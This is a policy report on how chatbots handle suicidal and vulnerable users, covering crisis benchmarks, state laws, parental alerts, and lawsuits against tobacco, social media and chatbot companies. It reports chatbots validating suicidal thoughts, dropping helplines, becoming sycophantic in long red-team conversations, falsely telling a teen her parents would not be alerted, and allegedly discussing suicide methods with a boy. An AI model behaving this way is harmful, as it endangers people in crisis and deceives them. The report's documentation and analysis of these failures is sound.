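| Switch off advertisements and romantic role play | Very little | Yes |
| Have an employee read the conversation | A stranger sees something private | Only for the most serious alarms |
| Tell a parent | Fright, lost trust, sometimes danger | No |
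| Call the police | Possible detention or violence | No |

Asking people about suicide is safer than many assume. Tommy Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014, and none had found that asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts.

### What chatbots say to people in crisis

Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, propose that chatbots block or redirect risky content such as self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off the conversation may amount to abandoning someone in a crisis. A chatbot can refuse to discuss methods of self-harm and still keep talking to the person, so there is little reason to restrict it further.

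Most current models avoid saying anything harmful but often leave out things that would help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 chatbot models on 718 conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and a weighted checklist of what a good reply should do, and three AI models judged the chatbots' replies. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted requirements and the best met 88.4%. The clinicians' reference answers met 98.7%, though the clinicians had the checklist when they wrote them.

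The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content but only 46% on calming the person down. The best model scored 74.6% on calming, so other companies could probably do much better. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model had recognised everything it should, it still left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. The model did offer some route to human help in most of those conversations, but in 5.5% of them it never offered any.

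Meta's Muse models took the top three places, and in 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, the company that built the test. But a panel of different AI judges produced almost the same ranking, and an older Meta model came last. A bigger limitation is that most of the conversations had three user messages or fewer. The researchers separately collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one Google model misbehave. The testers succeeded in 18, most often by getting the model to be sycophantic.

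*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) also describes problems in long conversations, in this case between several chatbots and a simulated suicidal teenage girl. By the eleventh turn of one conversation, Gemini was treating her wish to escape as a desire for peace and suggesting distractions without mentioning a helpline. In another, Grok gave her crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. A detector that checked only for a phone number would have passed Grok's reply.

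Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other conditions common among young people. The Youth AI Safety Institute later tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the test messages called for some crisis resource. ChatGPT offered one in reply to 77% of them before the launch and 74% after. The share of replies that named a helpline fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for depression. But the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and the reviewers thought much of the advice was sound.

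OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, so the teen version may not explain the decline. The most worrying change is that the chatbot asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these 201 messages contained a question, often to check the teenager's immediate safety. Afterwards, only 13% of replies contained one. When someone writes that a friend has sent a picture of a cut and said goodbye, the obvious reply is to ask where the friend is.

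### Referral and escalation

All twelve state laws require detection and referral, but Tobey and colleagues show that their other requirements differ. Some cover additional harms, such as eating disorders in Washington's law (MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*). Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a procedure for users who show severe or recurring signs of crisis.

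Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is the most demanding law. It requires a link to 988, the national suicide and crisis helpline, and then "additional intervention" for anyone who continues to express suicidal thoughts. The operator must use clinical best practice to decide what that intervention is. This is sensible, because someone who has ignored a helpline number twice will probably ignore it a third time. A clinician might ask whether the person has a plan, help them put the pills out of reach, and agree on whom they will call that night. The law leaves these choices to the company, so a regulator will need some way to tell good practice from bad. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) suggests one. Its clinicians reduced their judgement to four checks on a chatbot's reply, which cover crisis resources, referrals, medication and whether the reply reinforces the problem.

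Oregon's operators must also publish the number of referrals they make each year. In Britain, a betting company must check that it contacts at least as many customers as the known rate of problem gambling would suggest. A regulator could judge chatbot referrals the same way. If a chatbot has a million weekly users and makes only 300 referrals in a year, its detector is probably missing most people in crisis.

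A high count of helpline referrals proves less, since a company could inflate it by showing everyone a helpline. ChatGPT's teen version offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 messages about attention deficit disorder that needed none, and teenagers who see such messages constantly may stop reading them. The count also doesn't show whether anyone called. Letting people connect to a helpline directly from the conversation would probably do more good than displaying its phone number, because each extra step is hard for someone in crisis.

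### Human review

A trained employee can notice that a message came from a novelist, or that an apparent joke was serious. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, they would pass on 1,215 true and 499 false alarms from the 11,335 in the example. About 71% of the alarms they passed on would be right, compared with 12% before review. That is accurate enough for some responses that were unacceptable at 12%.

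At these rates, a service with a billion weekly users would get over 11 million alarms a week. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each could handle 480 in a 40-hour week, so reviewing every alarm would take about 23,600 people, and all of them would be reading strangers' most private conversations. Human review therefore makes sense only for signs of immediate danger, such as a named method and a time, and the chatbot has to keep helping while the reviewer reads.

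### Telling a parent

California's SB 1119 gives companies a choice about alerting parents, according to the final text set out in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If an operator decides that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both. An operator that notifies a parent must tell the child it is doing so, and it cannot choose this option if notice would put the child at risk of serious harm. Notice to a parent becomes compulsory only after the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, and then only if it is practicable.

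An earlier, stricter draft would have required companies to notify linked parents within 12 hours of signs that a child was at substantial risk of harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Under the final law, a company that offers the helpline doesn't have to alert parents, even when an alert might prevent a death. That is a serious weakness, because a parent can do things a helpline can't, such as lock away a gun or sit with a child all night.

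OpenAI already offers parental alerts, but the Institute's tests show that parents can't rely on them yet. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That may explain some of the failures, but some accounts had been linked for longer. Alerts did arrive on two accounts with weeks of disturbing messages. Before the August launch, one came three hours after the first crisis message and another three days after. The Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history, but four alerts in all are too few to establish that.

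Automatic alerts to parents are also dangerous, as one of the Institute's invented teenagers shows. She was 14, her mother was dead, and she lived with an abusive father, who would have received the alert. SB 1119's exception covers her, but software may not notice the abuse, especially if she mentioned it weeks earlier. A better rule would require the helpline connection in every case, but alert parents only after a trained reviewer had confirmed the danger and looked for signs of abuse. Teenagers should also be able to choose another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to be alerted instead.

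### Calling the police

Neither California's law nor Oregon's requires companies to call the police about a suicidal user, which is probably right in most cases. Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can be dangerous for people in minority groups, who face a higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines for fear of being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. If the user is an adult, contacting a friend they chose in advance would usually be better.

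Threats against other people are different because the potential victims have no say. The Assembly committee recounts the case of an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged her messages about gun violence eight months earlier, and the company banned her account but did not tell the police. A ban alone achieves little because the person can open another account, as she did. In hindsight the company should obviously have called the police, but it would have had to pick her out from everyone else who wrote about shooting people, most of whom would never do it. A reasonable rule would require a report when a reviewer finds a specific and credible threat to others.

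### Privacy and the fear of confiding

The privacy objection is weaker for detecting a user in trouble than for the steps that follow. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so a check for suicidal intent reveals little that the company didn't already have. Human review, parental alerts and stored records do reveal something new. When a company sends a crisis alert under SB 1119, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. A family may need them to find out what happened, but they are also a lasting record of a teenager's crisis. Companies should store them separately and bar their use for advertising or training.

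A harder objection is that people value chatbots for not judging them, and may stop confiding in one that they expect to alert someone, such as a parent. Evidence from medicine suggests this fear is justified. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues published a randomised trial in which some teenagers heard a doctor promise confidentiality. The promise raised the share willing to disclose sensitive information from 39% to 47%, and the share willing to return from 53% to 67%. The effect might be larger with chatbots, because a teenager can switch in a minute to one that has no crisis protocol.

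This is a reason to keep alerts rare, but not to hide them. The Institute found that ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although her account had parental alerts switched on. If a teenager confides because of that assurance and her mother then gets a message, the girl may never confide in a chatbot or her mother again. SB 1119 requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. Companies should also explain what would and wouldn't trigger an alert, so that a girl who is sad about a break-up knows she can still talk about it in private.

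## Lawsuits against tobacco, alcohol, gambling and social media companies

Unlike a legislature, which can set rules before anyone is hurt, a court usually acts after someone claims that a company has done harm. But lawsuits can work much like regulation, because a settlement may contain time limits or advertising bans as detailed as those in a statute. American smokers sued cigarette companies for forty years and got nothing, but state governments then sued the same companies and obtained more than $200 billion. In 2026 the states won a smaller settlement from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

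### Why smokers kept losing

Smokers began suing in 1954, soon after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, and filed more than 800 claims over the next four decades. The companies argued both that nobody had proved cigarettes cause cancer and that smokers had chosen to take a well-known risk. These arguments were hard to reconcile, but a jury could reject a smoker's claim by accepting either one.

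The law also favoured the companies. A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, wrote that "good tobacco" isn't unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. A smoker therefore had to show that something was wrong with the cigarettes beyond the usual danger of smoking. From 1966 Congress required a warning on every packet, which made it harder to claim that a company had failed to warn smokers.

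Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked since her teens, came closer to winning than most plaintiffs. She sued in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury found that one company, Liggett, should have warned her before 1966, but it put 80% of the blame on her. It awarded $400,000 to her husband and nothing to her estate. An appeals court threw out the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law on cigarette warning labels blocked some of the family's claims but not others, and the family dropped the case instead of paying for another trial.

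Few families could afford a nine-year lawsuit. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds attributed the industry's success in court to making plaintiffs spend all their money.

### How the states got round the defence of choice

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Because the plaintiff was a state, the companies couldn't argue that it had chosen to smoke. The state could also rely on statistics about all its patients instead of proving what had caused one person's cancer, and it hired private lawyers who would be paid only if it won. More than 40 states eventually sued.

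The claim for medical costs had a weakness. The economist Kip Viscusi calculated that smokers save governments money, because they pay cigarette taxes and often die before they need much in pensions or nursing care. But that argument is hard for a tobacco company to make to a jury.

In 1994 thousands of pages of documents from Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, reached Congress and the press. A paralegal had copied them while working for the company's lawyers. In one of them, a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath in April 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Minnesota's lawsuit later forced the industry to hand over about 35 million more pages.

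These documents damaged the companies' defence that smokers had chosen to smoke, even in suits by individual smokers. People can't freely accept a risk that the seller is hiding from them, and someone addicted at 15 has less choice about smoking at 40.

Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately with the tobacco companies in 1997 and 1998, for a total of about $40 billion over 25 years. The companies settled because a trial had become too risky, so no jury in the four cases decided whether they owed the states for medical care.

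### What the 1998 agreement did

The other 46 states settled together in November 1998 with the four largest cigarette companies. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the companies promised to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, closed their main lobby group, and put their internal documents online. They also paid for a foundation, which ran the "Truth" campaign to tell teenagers how the industry had misled people. In return, the states dropped their claims for past and future medical costs. Individual smokers could still sue, and many have since won with the help of the companies' documents.

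The companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the agreement, so smokers paid much of the settlement's cost. Douglas Levy and Ellen Meara estimated that this raised the price of a pack by 21%. Using the records of 10 million births, they found that smoking among pregnant women fell much less after the agreement than expected from earlier research on prices.

The share of American high-school pupils who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003. States were also raising their own tobacco taxes in those years, so the agreement doesn't account for all of the decline. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated that the Truth campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

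The agreement did not require the states to spend the money on tobacco control, and they spent little of it that way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that between 2000 and 2005 states put about 30% of the money towards health care, 23% towards budget shortfalls and 3.5% towards tobacco control. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculated that in the 2024 budget year, states would collect $25.9 billion from tobacco settlements and taxes and spend 2.8% of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit.

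Some states came to depend on the settlement payments. Several sold bonds backed by future payments, and those bonds lose value if people stop smoking faster than expected. In 2003, less than five years after the settlement, an Illinois court required Philip Morris, the industry's largest company, to post a $12 billion bond to appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that this could prevent it from paying the states, and more than 30 of them asked the court to reduce the bond.

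### Why suits against alcohol companies mostly failed

Drinkers and their families have sued brewers and distillers on similar grounds, with much less success. In 1989 a Seattle jury rejected a claim by Candace Thorp, who had drunk Jim Beam bourbon heavily while pregnant and whose son was born with fetal alcohol syndrome. The bottles then carried no warning about pregnancy. In 1991 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled that distillers had no duty to warn people that heavy drinking can lead to alcoholism, because the risk was common knowledge. By then every bottle carried a federal warning, which made later claims even harder to win.

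In the 2000s, parents sued alcohol companies for advertising to teenagers. A federal appeals court dismissed some of these suits in 2007, largely because a teenager who gets drunk has usually obtained the alcohol through someone else's illegal act. American law often holds that other person responsible. For example, someone hit by a drunk driver can sue the driver and often the bar, and so has less reason to sue the brewer.

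The states never brought a joint case against alcohol companies as they had against tobacco companies. Most people who drink come to little harm, so a brewer can plausibly blame the harm on how some people drink. Alcohol companies also had no equivalent of the tobacco documents, which mattered because a jury will more readily blame a company that knew something its customers didn't.

### Where suits against betting companies stand

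American courts have mostly held that a casino owes no duty to protect customers from their own gambling. Sam Antar, a New Jersey gambler, sued BetMGM, an online casino operator, after placing more than 100,000 bets in nine months. He said its staff kept sending him bonuses even though they could see he had a gambling problem. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024. New Jersey regulates its casinos in great detail, and the judge reasoned that if the state had wanted to give problem gamblers a right to sue, it would have said so.

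Newer suits rely on consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. The Public Health Advocacy Institute, whose lawyers had worked on tobacco cases, sued the betting company DraftKings in Massachusetts in 2023 over a "$1,000 bonus" for new customers. To get the full amount, a customer had to deposit $5,000 and bet $25,000 within 90 days. A judge let the suit proceed in 2024. The city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and its rival FanDuel in 2025, alleging that they used customers' data to target people with gambling problems. Plaintiffs in these suits don't have to prove who is to blame for an addiction, because a misleading offer is unlawful whether or not the customer becomes addicted.

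Graham Calvert, a British greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to bar him. Its staff agreed but let him keep betting, and he lost about £2 million. The High Court found in 2008 that William Hill had failed in its duty to him, but it awarded him nothing because he would probably have ruined himself with another bookmaker. A chatbot company could similarly argue that a user who was already talking to several companion chatbots would probably have come to the same harm without its product.

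### The first verdicts against social media companies

Social media companies had extra protection from Section 230, a 1996 federal law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs therefore blamed the platforms' design or the companies' own statements. A briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice describes the state's case as being about Meta's conduct, not its content moderation. The state alleged that Meta had called its platforms safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees.

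New Mexico's case against Meta went to trial in two parts. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that a jury heard the consumer protection claims from 2 February to 24 March. The jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. It counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, a total of $375 million.

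Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta and YouTube the next day. The case was the first individual test case to reach trial out of thousands. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

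An award of $6 million is trivial for companies of this size, but 3,000 such awards would come to $18 billion. The companies have since avoided a second verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two young people chosen for test trials settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial settled with every company. Two more teenagers were due to go to trial in the autumn, but Meta settled with both by 30 October, and Snap, the last company left in the case, settled on 2 November (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026)).

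The defence that users chose to use the product is weak against someone who started at age 3 or 9. But these cases don't settle the scientific question, because only one jury has reached a verdict, in one young woman's case, and the other individual cases ended without a finding.

### New Mexico treats harm to children as pollution

In the second part of the New Mexico trial, in May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. States have long used this claim against polluters. The judge compared Meta's platforms to factories that pollute, with psychological harm to children as the pollution. He found that New Mexico had a teen mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause", according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish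 $567 Million Fund*.

In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury's $375 million punishes the company for past misconduct, while the $567 million the judge ordered after finding a public nuisance pays to repair the damage over five years, through mental health screening, treatment and education (IAPP, *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*). About $420 million of the judge's award is for treatment (Source NM). The state had asked the judge for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). The court order ties the money to these purposes, which makes it harder for the state to spend it on roads, as it could have done with tobacco money.

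The judge also ordered changes to the platforms in New Mexico. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), these include a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings, hidden "like" counts, and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta must also ask for proof of age from anyone it knows or estimates to be under 13, although federal privacy law limits what data it can collect from children that young. The order sets no deadline. Meta is appealing, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects that to take months or years.

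The order doesn't restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or algorithmic recommendations, which critics consider among the most harmful features. Biedscheid reasoned that other platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta would harm it unfairly. Lawsuits have this limit because a court can normally give orders only to the companies being sued. California's new social media law, which restricts some of the same features for under-16s, avoids the problem by applying to Meta's competitors as well.

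### The settlement with 52 attorneys general

The largest case, brought against Meta by dozens of states in 2023, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The states alleged that Meta had designed features that drove children to use its platforms compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they obtained through the lawsuit. As in the tobacco lawsuits, the companies' documents made it harder for them to argue that users had knowingly accepted the risk.

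Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal worth over $1 billion, bringing the total to 52 attorneys general. New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak (ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026)).

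Under the main agreement, Meta will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years and must change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. The main terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Term | From Meta now | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | 2 hours across both platforms | 1 hour |
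| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Total payment | $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during the school day, offer teenagers a feed without algorithmic personalisation, and respond to 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. Its age checks must also meet accuracy limits.

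The states can check whether Meta complies through an independent auditor, who will have access to the company's data, staff and internal documents and will report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that if the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The public will see only summaries, whereas the tobacco agreement made companies publish documents that researchers are still learning from.

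Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day, making it a consent judgment, which a court can enforce like any other order. The Daily Journal reports that she worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to supervise them. Still, she didn't want to prolong the litigation "for a tweak". Unsupervised teenagers may be better protected than she feared, at least at first, because the limits apply unless a parent removes them.

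The settlement doesn't end the suits by individuals and school districts. It also leaves infinite scroll alone, as the New Mexico order does.

### The clause about rivals

About $5 billion of the money, and the stricter limits, depend on whether Meta's competitors, chiefly YouTube and TikTok, operate under similar terms. Bansal and Hendrix describe three ways this can happen. The competitors can settle, a law can impose the terms on them, or they can adopt the terms voluntarily and let someone verify that they have. They must also take on comparable payments.

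Meta would pay more if this happened, yet within hours of the settlement it published a letter urging YouTube and TikTok to join. It may care more about losing teenagers to competitors than about $5 billion spread over years, or it may not expect to have to pay. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the condition would be met, but the states now have a financial reason to make it happen by suing the other companies or passing laws. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* reports that some critics call this "regulatory capture via litigation", because Meta has helped to write rules for its competitors.

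The tobacco agreement dealt with rivals in a similar way. The four companies feared that small manufacturers that hadn't signed would undercut them, so the agreement reduced the four companies' payments to the states if they lost too much of the market. A state could avoid that reduction by making the other manufacturers set aside money for every cigarette they sold. All the participating states passed laws requiring this. The clause worked because each state could act alone and stood to lose money if it didn't.

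Under Meta's settlement, the condition about rivals may also no longer hold if a new competitor appears and doesn't accept similar terms. To count, the competitor must resemble the existing platforms and have at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it over four months. The definition excludes chatbots, so Meta can't escape its stricter limits by pointing out that teenagers have moved to Character.AI. This makes the settlement more stable, but the settlement doesn't encourage chatbot companies to adopt a night block, so a 15-year-old blocked from Instagram at midnight can still talk to a companion chatbot until morning.

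### How the payments affect what companies do

The tobacco payments are adjusted for inflation, but otherwise they rise and fall nearly in proportion to the number of cigarettes shipped. Each extra pack therefore adds to what the manufacturer owes, so it charges more, and some people smoke less. In effect, the states imposed a national cigarette tax without a vote in Congress.

Meta, by contrast, owes the same amount whether teenagers spend ten minutes a day on Instagram or the full two hours. It also can't pass the cost on to teenagers by raising prices, because they use Instagram for free. The payments may deter other companies from practices that could get them sued, but now that Meta has agreed to pay, it has no financial reason to reduce use further. Any further reduction depends entirely on the time limits and other design rules, most of which expire after ten years.

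The payments are also small relative to Meta's revenue, which was about $201 billion in 2025. Spread evenly over ten years, they come to between $1.21 billion and $1.71 billion a year, or 0.6% to 0.9% of that revenue.

New Mexico's two awards total $942 million, or about $440 for each of its 2.1 million residents, far more than the roughly $40 to $60 per person that the main settlement provides in the places it covers. Some of the difference is because the settling states accepted less money in return for certainty. They will get at least $12.1 billion, while New Mexico may lose on appeal.

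Penalties charged for each violation can add up to much more. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about an eighth of its yearly revenue, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and how it handles hate speech. Meta says it will appeal that too. The case wasn't about mental health, but the penalty is larger than all of Meta's August settlements combined. Unlike a fixed payment, a penalty of this kind gives a company a reason to prevent each additional violation.

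Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement puts AI developers "on notice" that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children. The states could also improve on the settlement's terms when they negotiate with a chatbot company. They could tie payments to failures that an auditor can count, such as the share of simulated suicidal users who are never offered human help. Hours of use would be a poor basis for payments, because an hour with a chatbot may be harmless or useful. If payments depended on failures, the company would save money each year by making its chatbot safer, and the states would have no reason to want people to keep using it.

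## Lawsuits and enforcement against chatbot companies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, brought the first wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company. Two years later, OpenAI alone faced dozens of private suits and nine from American states. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, which contain only the plaintiffs' allegations. No court appears to have found yet that a chatbot caused a user's death or illness, and the main rulings have only decided which claims can continue.

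### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had invested in the product. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself at 14 after months of conversations with the app's characters. She alleged that the company had recklessly released a dangerous product to teenagers.

The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then allow the claim. In May 2025 Conway let the product liability claims go ahead but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Futurism. (She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.)

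Garcia's lawyers called the ruling "truly historic" in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). Other courts can follow the ruling but don't have to, and Conway never decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. No judge or jury will decide that now, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and others over harm to minors, as Tech Justice Law's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) reports.

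### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025, four months after their son Adam killed himself at 16. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help write a note, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

OpenAI replied that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had bypassed its safeguards, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The two accounts could both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and discuss suicide methods in the next.

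Other families and users filed similar suits. In February 2026 a judge ordered twelve of them, including the Raines', to be assigned to a single judge, and paused them until that judge was chosen. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it (Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). Only two of the eight cases in the original request involved minors (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)). By August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). He does not appear to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

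More suits were filed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes one brought for Mathias Habib, who killed himself at 15. His family says he had no history of mental illness, that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, and that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT had convinced him that life was suffering. If the family can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue, as it did in the Raine case, that the boy was already suicidal. But teenagers often hide their distress, so the lack of another known cause doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

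Two other October plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Both are recovering and may be able to testify about what they believed at the time, which the families of the dead cannot do.

### Suits by governments

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. He had already opened an investigation that grew to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The suit makes ten consumer protection claims and tries to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Tech Times, 2026, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*). Florida also wants the court to declare a public nuisance, as a New Mexico judge did with Meta's platforms. OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam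 Altman and ChatGPT*), but in September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

Two weeks later Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The second request goes well beyond any state chatbot law. If the court granted it, a state judge would supervise the development of a product used worldwide.

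On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that its harmful products were safe. They also allege that it used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

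*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) includes OpenAI's response. The company says it has built protections for teenagers, that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. But the heaviest users could spend far longer than that. If 5% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent six minutes, the average would still be only 14.7 minutes (0.05 × 180 + 0.95 × 6).

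British Columbia has announced plans to sue OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said on 7 July that the province had hired lawyers in British Columbia and California (CP24's *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says* (2026)). The province blames OpenAI for failing to report the killer's activity on ChatGPT, according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*. In early September, the province said it was still exploring its legal options (Government of British Columbia, 2026). A lawyer's commentary, *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

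Victims and their families have sued without the province. They filed seven federal suits in San Francisco in April (Michigan Public, 2026), and people who were at the shooting filed thirty more in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

### What each legal claim requires

Most of the suits combine several claims so that a plaintiff who loses on one can still win on another. The details of these claims vary by state, but the main elements are similar.

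| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Design defect | The chatbot is a product, its design made it unreasonably dangerous, and the design caused the injury |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger, didn't tell users, and a warning would have prevented the injury |
| Negligence | The company owed the victim a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the injury |
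| Consumer deception | The company made a claim likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them |

California courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible.

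Product liability law is difficult to apply to chatbots because nobody designs the specific sentence that causes harm. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. The article suggests that chatbots may therefore not fit the usual analysis.

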